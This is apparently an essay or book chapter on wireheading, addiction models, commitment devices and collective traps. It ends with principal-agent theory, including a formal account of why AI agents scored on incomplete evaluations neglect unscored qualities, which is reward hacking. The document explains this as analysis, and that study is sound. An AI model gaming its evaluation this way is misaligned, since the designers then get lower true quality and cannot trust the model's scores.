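In Ainslie's theory, only belief connects tonight's drink with tomorrow's. The economist Miaomiao Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, adds a physical connection, the addiction itself. The addiction level changes as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, except that the person can take any amount he can afford. As in Becker and Murphy's model, past use harms him but makes each further dose more worthwhile. He is a sophisticate, and each self's choice depends only on the current addiction level.

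Let $Z(k)$ be the level that a self with level $k$ passes on to the next self. A *bright line* is a level $k^*$ at which the person stays, so that $Z(k^*) = k^*$, but his level rises if he is just below or just above it. If the line is at 10, someone at 9 drifts up to 10 and stops, while someone at 11 uses more and more until he reaches, say, 60, where even heavy use only replaces what fades. If the line is at abstinence, where $k^* = 0$, there is no level below it and any use starts the climb.

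The line restrains the present self because of how later selves would react to crossing it. With present bias, he would like them to use less than they will want to use when their turn comes. If he takes one more unit today, the next self inherits a higher level and responds to it, which costs the present self

$$(1-\beta)\,\delta\, w_a\, Z'(k).$$

Here $w_a$ is the immediate value of another unit of use, and $Z'(k)$ is how much the next self raises the level for each extra unit he inherits. Someone without present bias ($\beta = 1$) bears no such loss. For everyone else, the loss grows with how strongly later selves react. Their reaction is extreme at a bright line because a small step over it leads to the trap.

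To separate present bias from ordinary impatience, Dong finds the time-consistent person who would give the whole future the same total weight. His discount factor $\hat\delta$ satisfies

$$\frac{\hat\delta}{1-\hat\delta} = \frac{\beta\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$, $\hat\delta$ is about 0.82. Dong calls use excessive if it settles above the level that this more impatient but consistent person would choose.

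She proves that if $\delta$ is high enough, every equilibrium without a bright line ends in excessive use, even for someone who starts with a low addiction level. This is the pessimism effect again, since each self expects later selves to use heavily regardless of what it does. In an equilibrium with a bright line, someone whose addiction level starts below the line avoids the trap, but someone whose past use has already put them above it ends up in the trap.

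Dong also shows that people have reason to want such a rule. If past use makes further use attractive enough, then for every equilibrium without a bright line, there is one with a line that at least one self prefers and no self likes less. This holds at least for people who start near the line or above it. The benefit goes to people at or near the line. In the equilibrium that Dong constructs, those who start above the line behave exactly as they would without it.

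Abstinence lines withstand cravings better than moderation lines. Suppose that for one day a person craves the drug as though he were slightly more addicted than he is. If he is on a moderation line, he will cross it, however small the craving, because he must have been indifferent between staying on the line and bingeing. If he had clearly preferred to stay, a later self just above the line would have preferred to cut back to it, so crossing would have had no lasting consequence. On an abstinence line, he can clearly prefer to stay, because a share $\theta$ of any addiction always carries over and no later self can get back to exactly zero. If he does clearly prefer it, a small enough craving won't make him cross.

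A strong enough craving still breaks the rule, and the slip is then permanent, as in López's version of the abstinent equilibrium. An abstinence line is also not guaranteed to exist for everyone. Dong shows that one exists if the person's present bias is intermediate and the drug is so harmful that a time-consistent person would never use it.

More than 90 per cent of addiction treatment programmes in the United States aim for abstinence, and Dong suggests that her result might explain why. The prevalence of these programmes is weak support for her model, since programmes can be popular without being right about relapse. The model also doesn't easily explain smokers who fail several times and then succeed, because in it nobody above the line returns without help or some outside change. A line can also be too strict, because when $\delta$ is high relative to present bias, some equilibria hold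 people below the level that a time-consistent person would choose. Dong gives anorexia as an example.

A bright line works only because the bad equilibrium between temporal selves remains a threat, and only for a person who foresees that he would fall into it. Dong finds that naifs don't adopt bright lines, at least in a standard version of her model, and that time-consistent people almost never do. She assumes that the selves are already following the rule, and leaves open how someone who has stopped trusting his own resolutions would start following one.

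It is uncertain whether such a rule would work for an electrode. "Never press" is as clear as "never smoke", so someone who wanted stimulation only for pleasure could aim for abstinence. Portenoy's patient could not easily abstain, because she had the device to treat her pain. She needed a rule that limited her use, and such rules are more fragile. Dong's model also requires past use to make the next dose more attractive, but a month of weak laser stimulation did not have this effect on the Geneva mice. If people reacted the same way, a weak current would not create the trap Dong describes, so the prospect of that trap would not deter them from using it, although they might still use it too much.

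### Giving someone else the switch

Someone already above the line needs outside help because a rule can't help him. Dong mentions residential treatment, which lowers the addiction level, and naltrexone, a medicine that reduces the reward from use. Giving the switch to someone else leaves the addiction and the pleasure of pressing unchanged, but he can no longer press it.

Residential treatment also temporarily removes the option to hit. In the hit-or-refrain example with $x = 1$, an addict would not enter treatment today, because withdrawal now is worth −6 to him and continuing is worth −5.5. But he would book a place for next period, which is worth −3.7, if he expected to abstain afterwards. He would not book if he expected to return to constant use as soon as he left, because booking would then be worth only −6.9. Treatment can return him to the point where the good equilibrium is available,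 but he will choose treatment only if he expects to follow that equilibrium afterwards.

Naltrexone lowers $x$, the pleasure of a hit. If $x$ falls below 0.9 in the same example, constant use is no longer an equilibrium for a sophisticate. An addicted naif is harder to help, because even if a hit gave him no pleasure, he would take one more to postpone withdrawal, and would do the same next period. The medicine also works only if the patient keeps taking it, so unless somebody supervises him, he has to resist the temptation to skip it each day.

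Naltrexone might do less against an electrode than against a drug. It blocks opioid receptors, which matter for liking, whereas Berridge and Robinson concluded that wanting depends on dopamine. A person who took naltrexone might therefore enjoy the stimulation less but still feel driven to trigger it. This is an untested inference from separate findings. Pearce says the GLP-1 drugs developed for diabetes reduce craving while leaving pleasure largely intact. If he is right, they would suit this problem better than naltrexone.

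Whoever controls the switch must be able to refuse the user. The relatives of Portenoy's patient could limit her access only as long as they resisted her pleading, whereas the doctors who refused to give the anxious man more current had firmer control. The person in control may also have their own interests, and a user who cannot revoke the commitment is at that person's mercy.

A delay would require less trust. An implant could deliver current only if the user had requested it the day before. When he made the request, both the pleasure and the harm would lie in the future, so present bias would no longer favour the pleasure. With the payoffs used above, he would weigh a pleasure of 1 against a later harm of 2 and decline. Bernheim and Rangel recommend advance orders for drugs for a different reason, which is that they protect people from decisions made in the hot mode. The delay would work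 less well for someone with a hyperbolic curve, who can still prefer the smaller, earlier reward when both are some way off, as the choice between 50 dollars in one year and 100 in three shows.

Animals and people sometimes restrict their own choices. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons pecked a key whose only effect was to prevent a later choice between a little food at once and more food after a wait. Shoppers buy tempting foods in small packets even when large ones are much cheaper, and students set themselves deadlines for essays. Dong cites evidence from 2019 that people on low incomes will seek commitments to stay sober. This shows that some people foresee their own lapses, but naifs do not, so they see no need for a commitment and will not ask for one.

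Outside commitments may also weaken personal rules. Bénabou and Tirole find that the more external constraint a person has been under, the less self-control he can achieve. Their reasoning about memory suggests that someone who stays sober behind a locked door learns nothing about his own willpower, so he has no new reason to trust himself when he comes out. If they are right, the best commitments would leave the person some temptations he could resist on his own.

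### Pleasures that take turns

In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute wants to change the reward system so that nobody has to resist it. He thinks people could be happy all the time without regretting it. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. *Fast euphoria* is excited and comes from stimulants, exercise or the expectation of something great. *Slow euphoria* is relaxed and comes from opioids or a hug. *Spiritual euphoria* comes from meditation, philosophy or psychedelic drugs and concerns how a person sees life as a whole.

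Ordinary attempts to feel good all the time fail because of the *hedonic treadmill*, the tendency of mood to return to a personal baseline after good or bad events. According to Gómez-Emilsson, this happens because a pleasure weakens with repetition and coming down from it produces the opposite state. Too much of a calming drug leads to a long period of mild anxiety, and too much of a stimulant to mild depression. In his view, someone addicted to methamphetamine is trying to stay in fast euphoria while ignoring this feedback.

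He argues that an electrode in the right place apparently avoids both kinds of feedback, but that users may neglect everything else because nothing pushes them out of the pleasant state. Fast euphoria is especially risky because it reinforces whatever the person is doing at the time, so people on methamphetamine may repeat a single game or task for tens of hours.

His remedy is to restore some feedback in a painless form. Each kind of euphoria would temporarily make the person less responsive to it and make another kind easier to reach. He imagines a couple, Leona and Link, whose genes give them a daily cycle. They are highly motivated in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night, and the relaxation makes it easier to feel motivated again the next day.

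A reward redesigned to favor moving from one euphoria to the next has an advantage over a personal rule in the game between temporal selves, because the person would need neither foresight nor willpower. Suppose that staying in the same euphoria for another period is worth 4 and moving to the next is worth 12. Even a self that cared nothing about the future would move on. In Becker and Murphy's terms, more of one pleasure now would lead to less of it later, so no single pleasure would be addictive.

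But three switches used in rotation could keep a person from the rest of life as completely as one. Leona and Link avoid this because Gómez-Emilsson ties their morning euphoria to work and other people, a connection that has to be designed in because rotation alone doesn't guarantee it. The settings also have to stay fixed, because a person in the middle of fast euphoria who could edit them would have a reason to remove the part that ends it. The design therefore makes commitment unnecessary in daily life but depends on one large commitment at the start, when somebody installs the system and gives up access to the controls.

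The evidence covers only parts of the idea. Gómez-Emilsson analysed moods that hundreds of thousands of people had reported on a social network, choosing from 176 words. Moods generally drifted back towards a baseline, but people who described themselves as "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in positive moods for longer than expected. This suggests the hedonic treadmill is weaker for some pleasant states than for others. It doesn't show that one euphoria could be made to lead to another, and people who felt blessed may have had more stable lives. He acknowledges that the safeguards needed for working directly on the reward system do not exist yet.

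Olds's rats offer some support for the cycle, though Gómez-Emilsson does not mention them. They seemed to become sated with forebrain stimulation, so direct stimulation can apparently satisfy an animal enough that it stops, at least at some sites. But nobody has shown that satiation at one site makes stimulation at another more attractive, which the cycle would require.

### Raising the baseline

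Pearce proposes raising people's usual level of wellbeing by changing the genes that set it, while leaving the rest of the reward system much as it is. Mood would still rise and fall with events, but around a higher average, so bad news would make a person less happy without making them miserable. He contrasts this with an electrode, which delivers the same reward whatever happens. Because feelings would still depend on events, they could continue to guide behaviour.

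He would act on the brain's systems for liking, such as its opioid signals, rather than on the dopamine system that Olds's rats were probably stimulating. But he recognises that increasing liking while abolishing wanting would produce a contented creature with no motivation to do anything, and he agrees that this would be wireheading in the bad sense.

Pearce's main evidence that the proposal is possible comes from people who are already happy. In twin studies, genes account for 40 to 60 per cent of the differences in long-term wellbeing, and some people at the top of the range are active, sociable and clear-headed. Great happiness is therefore compatible with an engaged life, but raising someone's baseline might still weaken his motivation, because naturally happy people may differ from others in many ways at once. Heritability also describes only the differences within a population as it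 is now, so it can't be used to predict how far the average could be shifted. Researchers have found hundreds of relevant genetic differences, each with a small effect, so no single edit would be enough.

He also cites patients with severe depression who received stimulation of the subgenual cingulate, an area at the front of the brain. When the treatment worked, they returned to their jobs, relationships and interests and showed no sign of compulsion. However, these patients started far below the normal range of mood, so their recovery is weak evidence about people who start within it. The anxious man had also benefited from stimulation, in a different area, but still wanted more.

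A higher baseline could prevent addiction only if it reduced what a hit adds. If every payoff in the hit-or-refrain example rose by 10, all the selves would be better off, but the differences between hitting and refraining would stay the same, so the bad equilibrium would remain. A higher baseline could reduce what a hit adds if pleasure has a ceiling. If the most a person can feel is 10, a switch that takes him there adds 7 to a baseline of 3 but only 2 to a baseline of 8.

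Some observations suggest that unhappy people are more vulnerable to addiction. Becker and Murphy think many people turn to drugs because they are unhappy, and Gómez-Emilsson says that people with electrodes feel compelled to stimulate themselves when they are suffering but can hold off when they already feel good. Portenoy's patient, who was in chronic pain, fits this pattern. But it may not always hold, because the Geneva mice were neither hungry nor in obvious distress when many of them chose strong stimulation over fat. If an intense current can exceed any natural pleasure, even a happy person would have something to gain from it.

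Pearce's proposal requires less willpower than any rule or commitment, because a person doesn't have to choose a genetic baseline again each day. If the change is made before birth, the parents choose it, and they have to predict which balance of wanting and liking their child will be glad to have.

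## What happens when many agents can wirehead

Portenoy's patient ignored her family while she stimulated herself, which harmed them as well as her. The models of temporal selves leave out the harm to others because they include only what happens to the user. A society hardly changes when one person withdraws, but it could suffer badly if millions did, even if each of them had a good private reason.

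### The argument for decline

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (2018) that ways of stimulating the reward system will multiply and become cheap. People who use them may then stop working, maintaining what others depend on, having children and looking after their health. If this happens faster than societies can respond, it could contribute to a collapse.

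Electrodes are unlikely to spread in this way, since implanting one takes brain surgery and costs $30,000 to $50,000. Turchin worries more about methods that people can pass on as information or grow at home. In 2015 researchers engineered a yeast that produces an opioid. If people grew such a yeast at home, police could not stop them by intercepting shipments. Someone who already had a brain implant might need only instructions for changing its settings. An existing example is the "choking game", in which teenagers cut off their own air for a brief high. It requires no drug and killed at least 82 people in the United States between 1995 and 2007.

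The most dangerous method would look harmless at first. If it killed quickly, people would avoid it, and if the damage took many decades to appear, societies would have time to adapt. Turchin also thinks it would have to give users a reason to recruit others. An addict might offer friends a first dose and later sell them more.

The historical evidence for this argument is only modest. Turchin acknowledges that no addiction has been a global catastrophe, and that societies have usually either banned a new pleasure or accepted a milder form of it. By his figures, opiate overdoses killed 49,000 Americans in 2017, less than 2 per cent of all deaths. Most people know about opiates and never try them. He considers it very unlikely that wireheading alone would cause human extinction, partly because people enjoy different things and would not all do the same thing at once.

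In 2018 Turchin thought that brain-stimulating technologies could multiply within 10 to 30 years, too fast for new customs and laws to keep up. We can learn little about this from the known human cases of direct stimulation, because doctors installed or operated the devices in all of them.

### Ten people with a switch

A small game shows why people might withdraw even if they could all foresee the result. The numbers are invented and illustrate the argument without estimating anything. Ten people each choose whether to work or to press a switch. Each worker provides 0.5 to every one of the ten, including himself, and gives up 3 of private pleasure. If $n$ people work, the payoffs are

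$$\text{worker: } 0.5n - 3 \qquad\qquad \text{wireheader: } 0.5n$$

where 0 is the value of pressing the switch when nobody works.

| Others who work | Payoff from working | Payoff from pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 4.5 |

Each person always gets 2.5 more by pressing than by working, so all ten press and get 0, although they would get 2 each if they all worked. This is the two farmers' dilemma with more players, and the bad equilibrium is stable because anyone who goes back to work alone falls to −2.5. If seven people agreed to work, they would get 0.5 each, but the other three would get 3.5 each without working, so everyone would prefer to be one of the three.

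The least realistic assumption is that a worker shares everything he produces equally, since most people work for pay. Each worker in the game produces 5. If he kept 2.8 of it and all ten shared the rest, he would get slightly more than 3 from working, so he would choose to work. The trap is therefore most plausible for useful activities that nobody pays for, such as caring for a neighbour. It also becomes more plausible if people can live comfortably without working, and Turchin expects mass unemployment and a basic income to increase the demand for artificial pleasure.

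But if people are unemployed because machines do the work, others also lose less when they withdraw. Suppose each worker could provide only 0.2 to each person. His work would then be worth 2 in total but leave him 3 worse off, so the group would be better off if everyone pressed the switch. That conclusion fails if the switch produces mostly wanting and little pleasure.

Concern for others can also keep people from pressing. Tomasik describes a parent who weights his own happiness at 1, each child's at 0.5 and his best friend's at 0.1. Nozick's experience machine would satisfy only the first of these concerns, so Tomasik thinks such a person would refuse it. In the ten-person game, though, even a weight of 0.5 on all nine others is not quite enough. One person's work gives the other nine 4.5 in total, which he would count as 2.25, less than the 2.5 he would give up by working. Few people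 care about strangers as much as about their children, so concern for others will probably protect families better than whole societies.

### A trap that economists have measured

Economists have found something similar to this game in social media, though nobody has run the game itself with electrodes. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) defines a product market trap as a product that people feel pressure to use because others use it, even though they would prefer it not to exist. The researchers tested for one with more than 1,000 American college students.

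They first asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so students had no reason to misstate their price. They then asked students the same question, this time assuming that all other participants at the university would also receive an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to receive, for all participants, including themselves, to deactivate at once.

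| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit while others stay | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| To quit when others also have an offer to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| For everyone to quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users who would be better off if everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

We can treat the answers for TikTok as a game in which a world without TikTok is worth 0. The average user values the present situation at −24, and quitting alone would lower that by 55, to −79. If the other users quit, staying would still be worth about 39 more than quitting.

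| | Others use TikTok | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Use it** | −24 | 39 |
| **Leave** | −79 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The table exaggerates slightly, because it treats the second question as if every other user would leave, when only some would have accepted the offer. Even so, about 70 per cent of users placed a positive value on the platforms in that situation. A campus that quit together would therefore need a way to stop people from returning.

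The students were not simply hostile to technology, since only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without map apps. The result for TikTok is less secure than the payments suggest, because only 33 per cent of its users said they would prefer a world without it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the 2023 draft of the study, also reports that only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to take part. Some who refused mentioned missing out, so the sample probably lacks some of the most attached users. The students also thought there was only about a 45 per cent chance that the joint deactivation of Instagram would happen.

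As with direct stimulation, people can choose social media every day, pay to keep it, and still prefer a world in which nobody had it. But the mechanism is different. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out, which 76 per cent gave for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok. Fewer mentioned addiction. TikTok is harder to leave because other people are on it, whereas an electrode would feel the same if nobody else had one. Wireheading would work more like social media if it made people withdraw from each other, because someone whose friends had all withdrawn would have less to lose by joining them.

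### What sellers gain

Pressing is worth 2.5 more than working to each of the ten people, so if a seller with no competitors charged 2.4 for the switch, they would all still press. Each would end up with −2.4, instead of the 0 they get when pressing is free, and the seller would collect 24. A tax of more than 2.5 on each user would make all ten work instead, so nobody would have to pay it. But a tax would do little to deter someone in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode.

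A seller can also attract customers by making life without the product worse. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators look closely at these features. They also suggest that groups agree to spend time offline together, though some of the researchers founded a company that organises such breaks.

A seller might profit by limiting how much each customer can buy. Gao (2024), in *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods*, extends Bernheim and Rangel's model so that a calm person chooses any amount up to a limit, while a person triggered by a cue consumes the full limit. Someone who fears losing control may stay away unless the seller sets a limit. A recovering alcoholic, for example, might go back to bars if he knew the staff would refuse to serve him once he was drunk.

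In Gao's numerical example, lowering the limit from 10 units per period to 8 makes a person who considers the future better off. He also consumes more in his calm periods, whatever his level of addiction, because a lapse has become less dangerous. Gao proves that a tighter limit never hurts such a person, provided that his payoff falls as he becomes more addicted and that the limit stays above the amount at which further use stops being enjoyable even in the short run. In the example, that amount is 4.5 units, which is what a person who ignored the future would choose. Gao suggests that a tighter limit would also raise a seller's profit, but leaves this for later work. If this is right, a company selling direct stimulation might build in a daily maximum even if no law required it, and gain customers who would have been afraid of an unlimited device.

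### Would wireheaders die out?

The ten-person game doesn't model reproduction, so it ignores the tendency of wireheaders to leave fewer descendants. Tomasik argues that if a drug is common for long enough, evolution will favour individuals who don't find it very rewarding. Boredom may be an older defence of the same kind. Without it, an animal that learns from reward could keep returning to a single source until it died of exhaustion or thirst.

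Turchin agrees that selection would probably overcome wireheading eventually, perhaps by favouring minds that follow rules more than rewards, but he asks whether there would be enough time. Suppose that half of a population wireheads, that wireheaders have 80 per cent as many children as other people, and that all children do as their parents did. The share of wireheaders would take ten generations, or at least 250 years, to fall below 10 per cent. In reality children differ from their parents, so selection on inherited susceptibility could be slower still.

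Recruitment could reverse the result. In a second invented model, wireheaders are rare, and each recruits $m$ other people per generation. Wireheaders and recruits then leave a fraction $f$ as many successors as the same number of other people would, and the successors take up the habit. With $f = 0.8$ and $m = 0.5$, 100 wireheaders become 150 through recruitment and leave 120 successors in a population that is otherwise constant. With $m = 0.1$ they become 110 and leave only 88. The habit spreads if

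$$f(1 + m) > 1.$$

| Successors compared with other people ($f$) | Recruits needed per wireheader ($m$) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | More than 0.05 |
| 0.8 | More than 0.25 |
| 0.5 | More than 1 |
| 0.2 | More than 4 |

Selection easily eliminates a form of wireheading that leaves people unable to raise children, unless they are extraordinarily good at recruiting. A mild form can persist with very few recruits. This fits Turchin's view that the dangerous method is one that looks harmless. It also makes a seller's daily limit look less benign. Suppose that users of an unlimited device have half as many successors as other people ($f = 0.5$) and recruit 0.5 others each. The habit shrinks, because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If a limit raised $f$ to 0.95 and changed nothing else, each user would be better protected, but the habit would grow by more than 40 per cent per generation.

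The threshold depends heavily on how many successors take up the habit. If only half did, wireheaders with an $f$ of 0.8 would each have to recruit more than 1.5 others instead of 0.25. Recruits would also become scarcer as the habit spread, and the people left would be increasingly hard to tempt. Nobody has measured $f$ or $m$ for direct stimulation, but $m$ is probably close to zero as long as stimulation requires surgery.

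The model also counts time in generations, so it misses what can happen within one. A habit that left its users childless could never last in this model, but if it spread quickly between friends, most people alive at the time could still take it up. Selection might then make wireheading rare in the long run without preventing the collapse that Turchin fears.

### Survivors who feel nothing good

Selection favours whatever leaves the most successors, whether or not their lives are worth living. Gómez-Emilsson considers a person stuck in one kind of euphoria an evolutionary dead end, but he worries at least as much about the opposite extreme, which he calls a *pure replicator*. This is an intelligence that puts all its resources into surviving and reproducing, and does not care how its own or anyone else's experiences feel.

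Gómez-Emilsson (2017), in *The Universal Plot*, presents the danger as a choice between systems, such as brains or computers, that can do the same job. Each system has an efficiency $e$ and a *valence* $v$, how good or bad it feels to be that system. An altruistic intelligence considers both, while a pure replicator considers only $e$. Suppose system A has $e = 10$ and $v = -5$, and system B has $e = 9$ and $v = 5$. An altruist who values a system at $e + 0.2v$ scores A at 9 and B at 10, so it chooses B. A pure replicator chooses A. If both start in equal numbers and multiply in proportion to the efficiency of the systems they chose, the pure replicators will outnumber the altruists by ten to one after 22 rounds of copying.

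*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares this process to "Spiegelman's monster", a strand of RNA that shed everything it did not need for copying itself and outcompeted the original. The comparison also shows that the process requires special conditions. The strand could lose so much because the experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied it. Without that supply, it would have needed some of what it had lost.

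The argument also depends on misery being efficient. If system B were more efficient, pure replicators would choose it too and fill the world with happy minds they didn't care about. Gómez-Emilsson recognises this and expects good and bad feelings each to be useful for some tasks. He points out that happy people tend to be more motivated and productive, and that much of the economy already consists of selling pleasant experiences. But these are facts about human workers. In a scenario he takes from the economist Robin Hanson, employers copy digital minds that work almost without rest, and any feeling that wastes energy disappears.

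Such a takeover is unlikely among human beings, because they reproduce slowly and do not have children in proportion to how efficiently they work. Gómez-Emilsson suggests that a colleague who takes the stimulant modafinil to earn more may already be turning into a pure replicator, but this stretches his definition, since someone can work too hard and still care how he and his family feel. The danger is more plausible for minds that could copy themselves easily, if such minds had feelings at all. A law could forbid the use of systems that suffer, but Gómez-Emilsson fears that places with such rules would lose out to more efficient places without them. That would be another prisoner's dilemma, between societies, and an agreement would have to cover any society able to overrun the rest.

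## The game between whoever sets the reward and the agent that receives it

Someone deciding whether to press a switch takes the reward signal as given, but something determined what that signal would respond to. Economists call the relationship between whoever sets a reward and the agent that receives it a *principal-agent problem*. A principal wants something done and relies on an agent whose actions or knowledge the principal can't fully observe, so the principal rewards something observable and leaves the agent to decide how to earn the reward.

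Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate the danger with teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics argue that these teachers will drill the basic skills that are tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A teacher who does this isn't cheating, because the school has offered to pay for higher scores.

### Pleasure as an incentive

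Natural selection has no intentions, so it is a principal only metaphorically. The metaphor helps with a puzzle that *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) addresses. Genes spread when their carriers leave offspring, so why do people enjoy food for its own sake, instead of caring only about offspring and eating as a means to that end?

Rayo and Robson answer that genes and individuals hold different information. Fatty food helped our ancestors survive over a long period, so selection favoured people who liked it, even though no individual could easily have discovered its benefits. But genes can't contain the location of today's prey, which a hunter can see for himself. A hunter who is born liking fat and works out how to get it uses both kinds of information. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, a taste for particular goods can lead an individual to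 the choice that maximises his expected offspring.

Genes shape what a person wants, whereas an employer has to take a worker's preferences as they are. The principal's goal, in this case reproduction, can also fail without harming the person. Fertility has fallen as incomes have risen, and people readily give up expected offspring for other things they value. That is a failure only by the standard of natural selection, and a person who wanted a small family is no worse off.

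Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, ask how much happiness evolution should attach to each level of success. They assume that happiness has an upper and a lower limit, and that people can't distinguish between options that promise almost the same happiness. The best reward is then all or nothing. If a forager's best plan would bring in ten fruits on average, he should feel fully happy with ten or more and not at all happy with nine. Placing the full difference in happiness at one benchmark makes the best plan easiest for him to recognise. The benchmark moves with his past results and those of his peers, so he gets used to success.

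This could explain why some direct stimulation produces little tolerance. If people get used to success because the benchmark rises, the rise wouldn't weaken a signal that an electrode triggered after the brain had compared the result with the benchmark. Rayo and Becker don't discuss electrodes, so this is an inference, but it would fit the mice whose dopamine response to the laser hadn't weakened after a month.

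### How a useful habit becomes harmful

Smith and Tasnádi (2005), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, ask when forming a habit would have benefited a foraging animal. In their model, the animal can fill its stomach with two foods. It dies unless it gets enough of one scarce nutrient, and the amount in each food varies unpredictably. If the foods seem equally good, the animal does best to eat the same amount of each.

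If one food tastes sweet, it is probably rich in nutrients, because sweetness in the wild usually means ripe fruit or honey. In one version of the model, each food contains on average half the maximum possible concentration of the nutrient, and a sweet taste raises that average to two-thirds. The best share of the sweet food in the animal's diet also rises from a half to two-thirds, as long as the animal needs only a little of the nutrient compared with what its stomach can hold.

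The animal also has to learn how often the sweet taste will occur. If it starts with no idea, it should put the chance at one half. It should raise this to two-thirds after one sweet meal and to three-quarters after two. Each sweet meal is therefore a good reason to eat more of that food next time. Becker and Murphy assumed this pattern for addictive goods, but here it helps the animal survive.

Refined sugar breaks the connection between sweetness and nutrients. If every meal tastes sweet, an animal that still treats sweetness as a sign of nutrients will eat more and more of a food that is no better than the other one, and its chance of survival will fall with each step. Unlike the learner in Redish's model, this animal learns properly, but it draws a sensible conclusion from a cue that has become false.

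Smith and Tasnádi argue that heroin exploits the system that rewards eating sweet food. Sweet food makes the brain release its own opioids, which encourage further eating, and blocking their effect with naltrexone makes the food less pleasant. Heroin activates the same opioid receptors without any food, so its user follows an ancient rule to repeat whatever produces that feeling.

Smith and Tasnádi warn against extending the argument beyond opioids, which also have functions unrelated to food. They mention researchers who think people have used drugs long enough to evolve some defences. That objection hardly applies to electrodes, which are far too recent for such defences to have evolved. Knowing the cue is false may not protect people much either, since people who know sugar is bad for them still enjoy it.

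### A slow check on a fast learner

Selection might eventually correct a misleading incentive. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as one learning process inside another. The inner process learns quickly from signals that may be wrong. The outer process is slow and wasteful, but it depends on results that are hard to fake, such as death or bankruptcy. A company can judge itself by its number of daily users, but it will fail if it never makes a profit. Managers would learn very little from bankruptcy alone, because a single yes-or-no result can't show which of a million decisions was wrong.

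In 2018, researchers at DeepMind combined two processes to train programs to play capture the flag in a version of the video game *Quake*. Each program learned quickly from points it earned during matches. The researchers then replaced programs that lost with altered copies of programs that won, even if the losing programs had collected points. The alterations also changed how the programs valued different kinds of points.

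With wireheading, the outer process is natural selection, which doesn't help a person who is already wireheading. Selection also works only if survivors pass on whatever made them successful. Companies can't copy themselves reliably, so, according to Gwern, bankruptcy does little to improve them from one generation to the next.

Pain may provide a similar check within a single life. Leprosy and diabetes can destroy the sense of pain, and patients then injure themselves without noticing. The doctor Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks to warn these patients of heat or pressure. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When Brand's team added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again.

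These patients had a good reason to want the shocks but still disabled them just when they needed them. Natural pain works better partly because people can't turn it off so easily. Direct stimulation would give people similar control over their reward signals.

### When an engineer sets the reward

An engineer who trains a program is literally a principal. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this principal can never entirely prevent reward hacking. They apply the theory that Holmstrom and Milgrom developed for employees, and acknowledge that their central result is an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with applying the theory to AI in 2020.

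Wang and Huang start from four axioms: good work has several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity; the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are qualities; the agent responds to the evaluation; and the agent has limited effort to divide. A fifth axiom, needed only for agents that use tools, is that combinations of tools create further qualities to check.

Let $w_i$ be the true value of quality $i$ to the designer and $r_i$ its weight in the score. The agent behaves as if quality $i$ had the weight

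$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation scores it} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the score. The rest comes from the designer's real aims, as far as the agent has absorbed them. Engineers could estimate $\lambda$ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

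Suppose that there are two equally valuable qualities ($w_1 = w_2 = 1$) and the evaluation scores only the first, with $r_1 = 1$. Half of the agent's motivation comes from the score, so $\lambda = 0.5$. The agent has one unit of effort, and effort $e$ on a quality produces $\sqrt{e}$ of it. The designer wants to maximise $\sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2}$, which calls for an even split and gives a value of 1.414. The agent instead maximises

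$$\sqrt{e_1} + 0.5\sqrt{e_2}.$$

The agent splits its effort best when a little more effort is worth the same to it on either quality, so $1/\sqrt{e_1} = 0.5/\sqrt{e_2}$ and $e_1$ is four times $e_2$. It puts 0.8 of its effort into the scored quality and 0.2 into the other, and the true value falls to 1.342.

The general proof uses the ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$, which is lowest for the unscored qualities, at $1-\lambda$. Suppose the agent put as much effort into an unscored quality as the designer would like. Because returns diminish, it would then have to put more than the designer would like into every scored quality and no less into the other unscored ones. This would exceed its budget, so the agent must put less effort into each unscored quality than the designer would like.

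The proof is sound, but it relies on a stronger assumption than the axioms. An evaluation that reports the sum of two qualities satisfies the second axiom, because it gives one number for two things. Yet an agent that maximised the true sum would split its effort evenly. The distortion arises because the score leaves something out. Most evaluations of open-ended work probably do leave something out, but this does not follow from their being finite.

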